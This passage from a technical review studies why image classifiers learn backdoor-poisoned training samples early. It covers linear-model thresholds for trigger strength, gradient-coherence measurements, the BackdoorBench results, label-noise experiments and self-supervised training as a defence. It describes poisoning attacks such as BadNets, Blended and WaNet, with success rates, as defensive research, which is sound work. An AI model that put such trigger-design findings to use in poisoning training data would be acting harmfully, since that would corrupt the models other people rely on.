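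A trigger can also be easy to fit without being learned early. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, consider a linear classifier whose clean data occupy only some of its input dimensions. A trigger in an unused dimension lets the classifier fit every clean and poisoned sample at once. When there are enough unused dimensions, a random direction usually works as the trigger. The number of poisoned samples needed does not grow with the clean dataset, so they can be a tiny share of it.

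Manoj and Blum's result helps explain why a backdoor needn't harm accuracy on clean data, but it assumes a learner that finds a classifier with no training errors, however long that takes. Any trigger in an unused dimension satisfies the theorem's conditions, even one so faint that, by the first-step calculation, the model would learn the poisoned samples well after the clean ones.

### After the first step

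Later steps could in principle change the order. With cross-entropy, the pulls change during training, which complicates the calculation. With squared error, another common loss, the first step has the same direction, and the rest of training can be solved exactly if the data is unlimited and the steps are small. If there are also no random labeling errors, the order never changes. At the threshold, poisoned and clean samples then have equal average margins throughout training, while above it the poisoned samples' average margin stays larger and below it smaller.

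The table shows this version of the model with 10 percent poisoned samples and S² = 4. The margins after one step are relative, because their actual size depends on the step size. The target value for the margins after training is 1.

| Trigger strength | Clean margin, one step | Poisoned margin, one step | Clean margin, trained | Poisoned margin, trained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
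| 0 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.2 | −2.8 | 0.68 | −0.20 | 32% |
| 5 | 3.2 | −0.7 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 87% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 98% |

At a trigger strength of 5, the first training step moves the average poisoned sample away from its label, as it would a mislabeled sample. Yet the trained model gives the target label to 87 percent of test inputs with the trigger. The gap between the strength at which a trigger works and the strength at which the model learns the poisoned samples first is wider when there are fewer of them. When 0.5 percent of the samples are poisoned, a strength of 23 gives an attack success rate of 90 percent, but the model learns the poisoned samples first only above 40. Shen and Sanghavi's watermarks could fall in this gap, since their network learned them late but they still worked.

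Conversely, a trigger that the model learns very early can make a weaker attack. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study attackers who can use a trigger of any strength during training but only one of fixed strength afterwards, such as a sticker of limited size on a road sign. They prove that, for a family of linear classifiers, the attack success rate is highest at a moderate training strength and declines above it. When the training trigger is very strong, the model fits the poisoned samples with only a small weight on the trigger direction, and their gradients then fade.

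The model behind the table behaves the same way. Its attack success rate is 87 percent when it is trained and tested at a trigger strength of 5, but only 53 percent when it is trained at 10 and tested at 5, even though the poisoned samples are then ahead of the clean ones from the first step. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5 percent of the samples poisoned. Li and colleagues' rule that networks learn stronger attacks faster therefore fails when training and test triggers differ in strength.

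Flynn and colleagues also find that, for a given strength, a trigger works best along the direction in which natural data vary least. This effect does not appear in the first training step, which on average depends only on the class centers and the trigger. Later in training, natural variation limits how much weight the model can put on the trigger without making errors on other inputs. This supports the idea that a faint trigger is harder to learn when ordinary image content hides it, although the result concerns the trained model, not how quickly it learns.

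Data augmentation changes the threshold too. If random cropping removes the trigger half the time, the trigger's average effect on the weights is halved, and that effect helps fit the poisoned samples only half the time. The trigger term therefore shrinks to a quarter, and the threshold at a poisoning rate of 10 percent rises from 8 to 16. When the patch remains visible, cropping also moves it, and a linear model would treat the moved patch as a different trigger.

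None of these thresholds applies directly to an image network, because the value of S² was chosen for convenience, real image noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and a convolutional network can recognize a patch wherever it appears. The more general result is that, in the first step, doubling the strength of a shared trigger helps the poisoned samples as much as quadrupling their number.

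### Models that learn their own features

A linear model can only reweight the inputs it receives, whereas a neural network also develops new features during training. As noted earlier, Seddik and Seddik found that an attack's success depends on πα² with fixed features and on πα⁴ with an adapted one. They derived both rules from a linear model with one added feature. Its output is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

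where w contains the ordinary weights and c is a bias term. The additional feature squares the input's component along a direction u, and β determines how much the feature counts.

They compare a linear model, which has no squared feature, with a model in which u points along the trigger, adjusted for the natural variation in the data. For both, they solve for the w, β and c that minimize squared error on the poisoned dataset.

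In a linear model, the poisoned samples shift the weights opposite to the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the fraction of poisoned samples and α is the trigger strength. Adding the trigger to a test input shifts it by α along that direction, so the output changes in proportion to πα². The trigger strength needed to change the output by a given amount is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2), and grows as poisoned samples become rarer.

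With the squared feature, the poisoned samples also create a trigger detector. On clean data, the best value of β is zero because the two classes differ only in their average. Poisoning makes β negative by an amount proportional to πα², which moves any input with a large component along the trigger toward the target label. The feature's value on such an input is proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴. The required strength therefore grows only in proportion to π^(−1/4). Both power laws hold in the limit of very few poisoned samples.

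The difference is large even at realistic rates. Seddik and Seddik count π within one of two equal classes, so their 1 percent is 0.5 percent of all samples. At that rate and with S² = 4, a 90 percent attack success rate requires a strength of about 23 in the linear model, but about 7.5 according to their exact formulas for the model with the detector.

Their experiments support the two power laws. They measured the averages and variation of several image datasets, generated artificial data with the same statistics and fitted both models to the artificial data. For handwritten threes and eights, with 1 percent of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97 percent with the squared feature and 15 percent without it. For ships and birds from CIFAR-10, the rate was 53 percent with the squared feature and 33 percent without it. The 33 percent rate is not evidence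 of a backdoor, because the linear model also misclassified 34 percent of clean inputs. In a further test, neural networks that learned features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger than networks with fixed features.

The analysis covers only the trained model and assumes that the squared feature points along the trigger, so it does not show how long a network would take to find that direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other values, it turned toward the trigger, reaching a cosine of 0.95 with it for a moderate trigger and 0.64 for a very strong one. They report the final direction but not whether u turned toward the trigger before or after the model learned the clean classes.

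That timing could decide whether poisoned samples are learned before clean ones. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/55 with the trigger, and the detector's effect depends on the fourth power of that cosine. In a network with random starting features, the detector would therefore have almost no effect in the first steps. If the feature pointed along the trigger from the beginning, the first-step calculation, extended to include it, would put the poisoned samples ahead at a strength of about 9 instead of 40, again with 0.5 percent of all samples poisoned.

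The squared feature doesn't help separate the clean classes in this model, because a linear rule already separates them as well as possible. With real photographs, however, recognizing an airplane also requires features that a network has to learn. Feature learning can therefore speed up both tasks, and the learning order depends on which features develop first.

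## Measurements of gradients and internal representations during training

In the linear model, a shared trigger speeds up learning because it aligns the gradients of the poisoned samples. A real network's features change during training, so researchers have to measure that alignment as it develops. Some have recorded the gradients of individual samples, while others have tracked internal representations, which are the values the hidden layers compute from an image.

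### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee proposed that gradient descent finds general patterns because updates that many samples share add up to a larger step than updates specific to one sample. Suppose one change to a network would help it fit both of two samples, and two other changes would each help it fit only one. The gradient of the first sample is then s + a, where s is the shared part and a is the part specific to that sample, and the gradient of the second is s + b. Their sum is 2s + a + b, so the step goes twice as far in the shared direction as it would for one sample. With 5,000 samples that share a trigger, the sum contains the shared part 5,000 times and each specific part once.

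Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured this by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients, then multiplying by the number of samples. The result estimates how many samples, including itself, each sample helps in one step. It is 1 if the gradients are mutually perpendicular and equals the number of samples if they are identical. For four samples whose gradients have shared and private parts of equal length, it is 2.5, because each sample helps itself fully and each of the other three half as much.

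They measured this for 50,000 ImageNet photographs while training ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. While the loss was falling, a gradient step on one photograph reduced the loss on about 20 samples, and this number peaked at about 40. When random noise replaced the photographs, the number usually stayed below 5. In another run, with random labels on half the photographs, the correctly labeled ones had more coherent gradients and the network learned them much faster.

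Chatterjee and Zielinski also tested whether early learning depends on the individual image or on its relation to other images. The photographs that ResNet-50 reliably learned early had more coherent gradients than those it learned late. But when trained on a single photograph at a time, the network fit both kinds equally fast, so the early photographs had an advantage only when the network trained on them alongside others.

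Depth can increase the advantage of a feature that many samples share. In a linear model of four samples, the gradient for a feature shared by all four remains four times as large as the gradient for a feature unique to one. If the model instead multiplies two weights for every feature, growth in one weight increases the gradient of the other, and the gap between shared and unique features widens throughout training. A backdoor trigger with a small initial lead over the clean features could extend its lead this way, but so could the clean features if they started ahead.

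The measurement can also be misleading. In AlexNet, an older image network, each random-noise image appeared to help 40 samples at the peak. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that each image helped only itself in the first layer, where the network seemed to be memorizing the noise, but coherent gradients in the later layers raised the average. Coherence can also be high for random data in the first few training steps, when all samples push the network away from a poor starting point.

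### The signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient

*BackdoorBench* uses a related measure from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*. The *gradient signal-to-noise ratio* of a weight is the square of its mean gradient across samples, divided by the variance of that gradient. The table shows this ratio for one weight and two sets of four samples. The gradients in the two sets have the same sizes and differ only in sign.

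| | Agreeing set | Disagreeing set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.0, −0.8, 1.2, −1.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Squared mean | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 50 | 0.01 |

The average gradient moves the weight ten times as far for the agreeing set, although its individual gradients are no larger. Multiplying every gradient by ten or duplicating every sample would leave both ratios unchanged. The ratio therefore measures how closely the gradients in a group agree, but not how large they are or how many samples the group contains.

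Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR images and averaged the ratio over all the weights. It rose early in training and stayed high with real labels, but stayed low with random ones. Even with real labels, gradients agreed only slightly across samples. In a simple network, the share of samples whose gradients for a weight had the same sign rose from about 50 to 56 percent.

They also derived how much of the improvement from a training step carries over to new samples. If every weight has the ratio r and the training set has n samples, the loss on new samples falls by nr/(nr + 1) of the fall in training loss. The formula holds for small steps early in training. Applied to poisoned samples alone, with r = 0.001, it gives 83 percent for 5,000 samples and 5 percent for 50. The network would mostly memorize the images in the smaller group, unless a stronger trigger raised r. With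 r = 0.1, 50 samples would also give 83 percent.

### Gradient records from poisoned training

*BackdoorBench* recorded the ratio separately for poisoned and clean samples while training PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under the Blended attack. The poisoned samples had a much higher ratio at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, especially in the early epochs. They also had much larger gradient norms. The paper concludes that these two differences explain why the network learns poisoned samples quickly.

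They report an exception at low poisoning rates. At 0.1 percent, or 50 images, the poisoned samples still had a high ratio and long gradients, but their combined effect was too weak to dominate the updates. Clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1 at that rate, so the average poisoned gradient would have to be 999 times as long as the average clean one to have an equal total effect. At 10 percent, it would have to be only nine times as long.

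The linear model also shows that higher agreement does not guarantee earlier learning. At the first step, the ratio summed over all weights is S² + α² for poisoned samples and S² for clean ones. With S² = 4 and a trigger strength α of 8, the ratios are 68 and 4, whatever the poisoning rate. But a strength of 8 is exactly at the threshold for learning poisoned samples first when 10 percent of the samples are poisoned, and far below it when 0.5 percent are. Poisoned samples can therefore have a ratio 17 times as high and still be learned last.

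The forgetting counts described earlier support the same conclusion, because in the weaker attacks the higher ratio did not come with a more stable fit. These counts also have a limitation, since a network cannot forget a sample it has never predicted correctly. A low count therefore indicates stable learning only if the loss is also low.

### How much agreement comes from the label

The researchers attribute the high ratio to the shared target label, which does not involve the trigger. A short calculation shows how much the label alone could contribute. For a weight that connects a feature in the last hidden layer to the "airplane" output, the cross-entropy gradient on a sample is (p − y)h, where h is the value of the feature, p is the predicted probability of "airplane", and y is 1 if the recorded label is "airplane" and 0 otherwise.

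In an untrained network, p − y is about −0.9 for samples labeled "airplane" and 0.1 for all others. Over clean samples from ten equally common classes, these values average to zero. If the feature h is not yet related to the classes, the mean gradient and the ratio are also zero. In a group where every label is "airplane", p − y is constant, so the ratio depends only on h. Many networks set negative feature values to zero. If h follows a standard normal distribution before this step, the ratio is about 0.47.

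This calculation doesn't involve the trigger, so the labels alone would produce a gap between the poisoned and clean ratios at the start of training. But sharing a wrong label does not seem to be enough for samples to be learned early, because Shen and Sanghavi's network fit systematically mislabeled samples after the clean ones.

Measurements on clean data also suggest that labels have a large effect on how well gradients agree. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) tested whether a small step that reduces the loss on one image also reduces it on another. In a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a step on one image at first consistently helped only images of the same class, though some agreement between classes developed later. The gradients of a clean group that spans ten classes will therefore look less coherent than those of almost any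 group with a single label.

A fair test also needs a group of clean samples from one class, which share a label and some image content, and a group of samples from many classes all given the same wrong label, which share only that label. If poisoned samples had a higher ratio than the mislabeled group, the trigger would account for the difference, provided that the groups had the same size and mix of original classes. *BackdoorBench* does not report this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone has made it. Fort and colleagues compared clean classes with one another but had no mislabeled or poisoned group, and Chatterjee and Zielinski spread their wrong labels over many classes.

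The long gradients of poisoned samples are just as ambiguous. They may simply be long because the network is badly wrong about these samples. In an untrained ten-class network, the error at the output layer is a vector of length 0.95 for every sample. It shrinks toward zero for a sample the network has fit and grows to 1.41 for one it confidently assigns to the wrong class. Mislabeled samples thus acquire long gradients because the network has not yet learned them. *BackdoorBench* instead suggests that the long gradients arise because the poisoned images come from different classes and look very different from one another. But the length of a sample's gradient does not depend on what the other samples look like, and varied images should make gradients agree less, not more.

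PreAct-ResNet18 uses *batch normalization*, which rescales each feature by its average and spread across the batch, so one sample's gradient depends on the other samples in its batch. Chatterjee and Zielinski consider individual gradients ill-defined in such networks and estimate coherence from the gradients of whole batches instead. For poisoned samples, the measurement could depend on whether they share a batch with clean ones.

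### How a network represents the trigger and the image

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared poisoned samples with clean samples of the target class, but measured mutual information instead of gradients. The *mutual information* between an image and a hidden layer is how much knowing the layer's values reduces uncertainty about which image the network received. If the values showed only which of ten equally common classes an image originally came from, the mutual information would be log 10, or about 2.3. If they showed nothing about the image, it would be zero.

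For each class, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the images and the last hidden layer at several points in training. An ordinary network can preserve every detail of an image in tiny differences between values, which makes this measurement meaningless. They therefore trained ResNet-18 and VGG16, another convolutional network, with random noise added inside the network, so that only sufficiently large differences survived. They used no data augmentation.

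In a BadNets attack that poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10, the network's last layer kept more information about poisoned images than about clean ones. In two-dimensional plots of the layer's values, the poisoned samples quickly formed a separate cluster, which later split into smaller ones. The researchers conclude that the network learned the trigger first but also encoded the original content of the images.

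The clusters support this conclusion better than the mutual information does. The BadNets trigger is identical in every poisoned image, so it adds nothing to the mutual information within that group. The high value must come from the image content, and it may only reflect variety, since the poisoned images came from all ten classes while each clean group contained only one. Mislabeled samples from ten classes could show the same high value.

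Blend gave the opposite result. The information about poisoned images was low throughout training and fell almost to zero by the end, while the samples formed a small, compact cluster far from the clean airplanes. The network had discarded nearly everything about them except the trigger. With WaNet, which warps the image slightly, poisoned samples initially mixed with clean ones and separated only later, and the final amount of information was higher than for Blend. When the researchers reduced the poisoning rate to 1 percent, the information fell rapidly to almost zero for both attacks.

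If a hidden layer gives nearly the same values for every poisoned image, the gradients of the output weights for those images must also be nearly the same. Gradient coherence among Blend samples could therefore increase as the network discards the image content, adding to any coherence present at the start. The network can learn BadNets samples early without their hidden values becoming nearly identical, so it does not have to ignore the image to use the trigger. The late separation of WaNet samples suggests that a whole group can share a trigger that the network does not detect at first.

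### Trigger size and model complexity

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied what makes a model receptive to a trigger. They trained models to minimize

L(clean) + b L(poisoned) + λΩ,

where L is the loss on each group, b is the weight given to the poisoned samples, and Ω is a penalty on complex models whose strength is λ. At b = 0 the model ignores the poisoned samples, and at b = 1 it treats them like any others. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test images with the trigger against b. Every point on it is a fully trained model, so a steep curve means that a little weight on the poisoned samples is enough, not that the model learns them in an early epoch.

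The slope at b = 0 is nonetheless related to gradient coherence, because it depends on the inner products between the gradients of poisoned training samples and those of test images with the trigger. The calculation also gives more weight to directions in which the clean loss is nearly flat, where the model can change without much harm to its other predictions. Unlike the first-step calculation, which measures gradient agreement before any training, the slope measures it after the model has learned the clean task.

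The researchers trained several simple classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The curves were steeper with more poisoned samples, a weaker complexity penalty, or a larger or more visible trigger. The larger patches were twice as wide and high. If every pixel changes by the same amount, this doubles the trigger's overall strength α, so faster learning of the larger patch does not show that it is simpler for the network to learn.

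Some strongly regularized models classified clean images accurately but did not learn the backdoor. Linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn it, while more flexible classifiers needed little change. Learning a trigger therefore requires some capacity beyond what the clean task needs, even when the trigger is only a patch in one corner. This complicates the idea that a network learns the trigger first because it is simple. The trigger may be simpler than the object in the image, but a model that uses both is more complex than one that uses only the object.

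For deep networks, the slope predicted attack success poorly. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Imagenette for ten epochs. Their estimate of the slope, rescaled to a maximum of 1, was 0.9955 with either 5 or 15 percent of the samples poisoned, but the attack success rate was 42 percent at the lower poisoning rate and 88 percent at the higher one.

### Coherence as a cause and as a consequence

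Some correlation between gradient coherence and learning speed follows from arithmetic. If two groups have the same number of samples, their per-sample gradients are equally long, and they train separately, the more coherent group must improve faster at first. Observing this does not establish why that group's gradients agree, because a shared label, a shared trigger or an easily detected trigger could each produce the same agreement.

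Learning also changes coherence. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues froze the first layer of a small network so that the network could not develop new features, the signal-to-noise ratio fell at the start of training instead of rising. A high ratio a few epochs into training may therefore result from features the network has already learned.

The ranking of two groups can reverse depending on when they are measured. Chatterjee estimated how much clean and mislabeled samples contributed to each decrease in the loss on MNIST. With 25 or 50 percent label noise, the clean samples contributed more at first, but the mislabeled samples contributed more once the network had fit most of the clean ones. To predict the learning order, researchers would have to measure the gradients before the loss curves separate, which is difficult because the differences are small. Chatterjee recorded 400 samples and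 600 weights, and found the difference over the first ten steps only somewhat significant.

Experiments that change how gradients are combined give stronger evidence of cause. Chatterjee clipped the most extreme gradients for each weight in every batch, which weakens updates that come from only a few samples. With enough clipping, the network no longer fit the wrong labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski found a similar effect on ImageNet when they split each batch into three groups of 256 samples and used the median of the three average gradients for each weight. After they replaced half the photographs with noise, ordinary training fit everything, but training with the median fit only the real photographs.

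The same intervention could test the role of coherence in backdoor learning, since it leaves the images and labels unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, each group of 256 would contain about 26 poisoned samples, so all three averages would include the trigger's contribution and the median should preserve it. At 0.1 percent, at most one of the three groups would contain a poisoned sample in about 87 percent of steps, so the median should remove most of that contribution. If the network still learned the trigger as quickly as in ordinary training at this lower rate, agreement among many poisoned samples could not explain the speed.

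## Experiments that separate the wrong label from the shared trigger

Most poisoned samples differ from clean ones in having both a trigger and a wrong label. Samples with only one of the two can show which changes the learning order. The table gives the results for all four combinations on CIFAR-10.

| | No trigger | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Clean samples: early in nearly every study | Clean-label attacks: ahead of the clean samples in the experiments of Li and colleagues |
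| Wrong label | Mislabeled samples: behind the clean samples in the experiments of Shen and Sanghavi | Other backdoor attacks: ahead with 5,000 poisoned samples (Li and colleagues), behind with 250 (Shen and Sanghavi) |

Adding a trigger to mislabeled samples can make a network learn them first instead of last, and samples with a trigger can be learned early whether or not their labels are correct. Both comparisons suggest the trigger causes the reversal. However, the experiments used different networks and numbers of samples, and some mislabeled samples are learned early without a trigger.

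### Wrong labels without a trigger

Shen and Sanghavi tested systematic errors by giving 40 percent of the samples in each class the same wrong label, so 2,000 of the 5,000 automobiles might be labeled "airplane". The network still fit the mislabeled samples after the clean ones, as it did when the errors were random. Shen and Sanghavi expected systematic errors to do more harm because they mislead the network in a consistent direction. But at noise rates of 10 and 30 percent, ordinary training reached almost the same test accuracy with either kind of error.

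The experiment only roughly tests whether a shared wrong label can reverse the learning order, because each class had its own wrong label, while a backdoor attack usually gives one label to images from many classes.

Systematic errors seem somewhat easier to fit than random ones. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) selected 60 percent of a CIFAR-10 training set with a rule that favors samples the network learns early. At a noise rate of 40 percent, 4.6 percent of the selected samples were mislabeled when the errors were random, compared with 10.2 percent when all mislabeled samples from a class had the same wrong label.

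*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports that accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 samples falls before it rises, as it did for the handwritten sevens and nines described earlier.

The 2,000 automobiles labeled "airplane" share image content as well as a label, so a network could fit them all by learning that automobiles are airplanes, but the 3,000 correctly labeled automobiles contradict that rule. Few images contradict the rule that links a trigger to the target label, because nearly every image that contains the trigger has that label.

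The linear model from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose that a tenth of all samples belong to the positive class and share a feature of strength α, such as an unusual background. A fraction q of them have the wrong label, and the rest are correctly labeled. All other samples are clean and lack the feature. The wrong labels push the weights one way along the feature and the correct labels push them back, so after the first step the mislabeled samples lead the other samples only if

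0.1(2q − 1)α² > 2(1 − 0.2q)S².

If every sample with the feature is mislabeled, q is 1 and the threshold is 8, the same as for a trigger at a poisoning rate of 10 percent (again with S² = 4). The threshold rises to about 12 if a quarter of these samples have correct labels, and to about 19 if 40 percent do. If half or more have correct labels, no feature is strong enough. In Shen and Sanghavi's experiment, wrong labels were the minority in every class.

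### Mislabeled samples that come early

Networks can learn wrong labels early without an attacker when most of a group of similar images are mislabeled. Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, found that networks rapidly memorize such errors early in training. The accompanying website, *Subclass-dominant label noise (SDN) in real-world datasets*, explains that mislabeled examples make up most of at least one subclass in such a dataset. For example, most of the red sports cars might be labeled "airplane", even though most automobiles are labeled correctly. The look of a red sports car would then work much like a trigger.

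Yuan and colleagues studied mislabeled samples that a network learns early, which they call *mislabeled easy examples*. They count a sample as learned once the network predicts its recorded label in two consecutive epochs. Their CIFAR-10 training set had 30,000 clean images and 20,000 mislabeled ones. The label errors were simulated, and their likelihood depended on the image. The researchers ranked the mislabeled images by when a first network learned them, split them into five groups of 4,000, and trained new networks on the clean images plus one group at a time. Test accuracy was lowest with the group the first network had learned earliest. A network already trained on the clean images also learned this group fastest, so these images seem inherently easy to learn.

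The mislabeled easy examples are easy to learn because they look like their wrong class. Yuan and colleagues took features from a network early in training and divided each mislabeled image's distance from the center of its wrong class by its distance from the center of its true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for the easy examples, and 54 percent of them were closer to the wrong class. For other mislabeled images, the median was 3.9, and only 5 percent were closer to the wrong class. One of the easy examples was an airplane against the sea, labeled "ship".

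The sea acts like a natural trigger. Seddik and Seddik cite a similar idea from Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), who argued that a backdoor is a strong spurious feature, a pattern that predicts a label but isn't part of what the label means. But the network already learns to associate sea with ships from correctly labeled ships, so the mislabeled airplane does not need other mislabeled images to share its background. The network can learn a backdoor trigger's association only from the poisoned images, which may be why their number matters so much.

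The network may also reverse its early mistake. Yuan and colleagues detect mislabeled easy examples by checking which of the samples learned early are later given a different label by the network with high confidence. In one test, this removed 300 additional samples, of which 91 percent were mislabeled. The network probably learns from other airplane images to ignore the sea, but in most attacks it has no clean images from which to learn to ignore the trigger. Yuan and colleagues mainly compared mislabeled samples with one another, so their results do not show that the network learns the easy ones before the average clean sample.

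Human annotators also tend to make mistakes that are easy to fit. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three workers to label each CIFAR-10 training image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has versions with 9, about 18 and 40 percent of labels wrong. For comparison, they generated artificial errors that confused the same pairs of classes at the same rates but fell on random images within each class.

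A ResNet-34 memorized the human labeling errors more readily than the artificial ones. With standard training, test accuracy was also 4 to 9 percentage points lower with human errors. Since the same classes were confused equally often, the difference must come from which images had the wrong labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that people mostly mislabel ambiguous or misleading images. When they divided each class into five clusters of similar images, the pattern of human errors varied between clusters far more than expected by chance. They counted a sample as memorized when the network gave any class a probability above 0.95, so the experiment does not show whether the network learned human errors before clean samples.

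### Correct labels with a trigger

In a clean-label attack, the image content and the trigger both indicate the target class, so early learning is expected. Suppose that a share π of all samples in the linear model have a trigger and a correct label, and no sample is mislabeled. After the first step, the average margin of the samples with a trigger is proportional to S² + πα², compared with S² for the clean samples. Their margin is larger however weak the trigger is, whereas wrongly labeled samples at a poisoning rate of 10 percent would need a trigger strength of more than 8 to overtake the clean ones. A wrong label therefore slows the learning of poisoned samples, even when they are still learned before clean ones.

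Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that the trigger can matter more than the label. Their network fit the SIG samples, which are correctly labeled and have a faint trigger, more slowly than the wrongly labeled BadNets samples. It fit the SIG samples faster than clean ones, but this could be partly because the target class was easy to learn. The 5,000 poisoned images may have made up that whole class, a problem already noted for *BackdoorBench*.

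CL complicates the comparison further because it distorts the images. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that these images are similar to those of other classes for a network, although not for people. If so, the labels are correct only to a human viewer. In the linear model, a distortion that erased all information about the class would put the threshold at 6 for a poisoning rate of 10 percent, only slightly below the 8 for wrongly labeled samples.

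### Triggers that vary from image to image

In experiments by Li and colleagues, networks learned the Dynamic attack quickly, which shows that a trigger does not have to be identical in every image to be learned quickly. *SoK*, a systematic comparison of triggers by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), describes SSBA, another attack whose trigger varies from image to image. SSBA uses a neural network to hide a string chosen by the attacker in each image. The pixel changes depend on the image, but the same network produces them all. WaNet similarly applies one warp to every image, which changes each image's pixels differently.

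Like the Dynamic generator, both procedures may leave traces that all the poisoned images share. Early learning in these cases is better explained by a common detectable rule than by identical pixels. It does not show what would happen if the triggers had nothing in common. Testing that directly would require thousands of equally strong patterns, each used in only one image.

WaNet also provides evidence on whether the trace must appear only with the target label. The attack has an optional noise mode, which adds randomly altered warps to other training images without changing their labels. When Huang and colleagues ran WaNet on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, turning on this mode lowered the attack success rate from 96 to 32 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 81 to 79 percent. In noise mode, warping alone no longer predicts the target label, so the network has to recognize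 the particular warp.

This agrees with the linear calculation, in which correctly labeled samples with the same feature raise the threshold. However, WaNet with noise mode still had a 99 percent success rate on CIFAR-10, so the effect is not universal. These figures describe trained networks, so they give no direct evidence about learning order.

### Features learned without labels

Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when a network learns its features without any labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data in three stages:

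1. They removed all labels and trained the network with SimCLR, a *self-supervised* method. SimCLR makes two random variations of each image and trains the network to give both similar internal values, but to give different images different values.
2. They froze these features and trained only the final layers, using every sample with its recorded label.
3. They kept the labels of the half of the samples with the lowest loss, removed the other labels and trained the whole network on both halves.

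The target class was cats. BadNets, Blended and WaNet each mislabeled 2,500 images as cats, or 5 percent of the training set. The BadNets trigger was a 2-by-2 square, and the Blended trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture. The fourth attack, a version of CL, distorted 1,250 images of real cats and added the BadNets trigger to them.

In two-dimensional plots of the features, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster after ordinary training but lay close to images of their true class after SimCLR. The table shows attack success rates for several versions of the procedure. Symmetric cross-entropy is a loss designed for noisy labels.

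| Training method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | CL | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 94–95% |
| All three stages, but with features from ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 82–94% |
| First two stages, cross-entropy | 5% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 80–82% |
| First two stages, symmetric cross-entropy | 5% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 81–82% |
| All three stages | 1% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 91–92% |

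Even ordinary cross-entropy produced almost no backdoor when the self-supervised features were frozen, although the training data still contained all the triggers and wrong labels. Some of the remaining 5 to 12 percent may be ordinary mistakes. These networks misclassified 18 to 20 percent of clean test images, and if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 2 percent of the other animals and vehicles would be classified as cats even without a trigger.

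The poisoned samples also kept a high loss, as mislabeled samples do early in ordinary training. Of the 25,000 samples with the lowest loss after the second stage, only 8 were poisoned under BadNets, 6 under Blended and 38 under WaNet. A random half of the training set would contain about 1,250 poisoned samples.

The CL samples also had a high loss even though their labels were correct, and only 13 of the 1,250 were in the lower half. The distortion may be one reason, but the cats without a trigger often had a high loss too. Under CL, 43 percent of the 375 images labeled "cat" with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with 98 to 100 percent under the other three attacks.

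In another BadNets test, Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 20 percent and plotted the second-stage losses. The gap between poisoned and clean samples was much wider with symmetric cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy. However, they rescaled both losses to run from 0 to 1, which can widen the gap even if the predictions are identical.

With the weights used in the experiment, symmetric cross-entropy depends mostly on 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label. Suppose p is 0.8 for a clean sample, 0.05 for a poisoned one and 0.0001 for the worst sample in the dataset. Cross-entropy, divided by its value for the worst sample, is about 0.02 for the clean sample and 0.33 for the poisoned one. The corresponding values of 1 − p are 0.20 and 0.95. Changing the loss measure therefore more than doubles the gap between the clean and poisoned samples,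 even though what the network has learned is the same.

Huang and colleagues also tried two other losses designed for noisy labels, generalized cross-entropy and active passive loss. With all three stages and the original poisoning rates, these two losses and symmetric cross-entropy each kept the attack success rate below 2 percent, with clean accuracy between 91 and 93 percent. The features seem to matter more than the loss, because symmetric cross-entropy and the third stage did not prevent the backdoor when the features came from ordinary training.

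These results are evidence against the idea that a shared trigger is enough for early learning. All the poisoned samples still shared a trigger, but the final layers could use it only if the frozen features responded to it. If they didn't, the poisoned samples' gradients in the final layers would have little in common beyond the shared label. The experiment is therefore consistent with both gradient coherence and feature simplicity as explanations.

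### Damage to the trigger

The missing labels may not be the only reason for these results, because SimCLR also alters images much more than ordinary training does. It crops, resizes and blurs them and distorts their colors. Huang and colleagues argue that this damages the triggers.

For example, a square crop with half the area of a CIFAR-10 image is about 23 pixels wide and has 100 possible positions. If the trigger is a 2-by-2 square in one corner, only one of these positions keeps the whole trigger, and 96 remove it entirely. The network then has little chance to learn a feature for the trigger, with or without labels.

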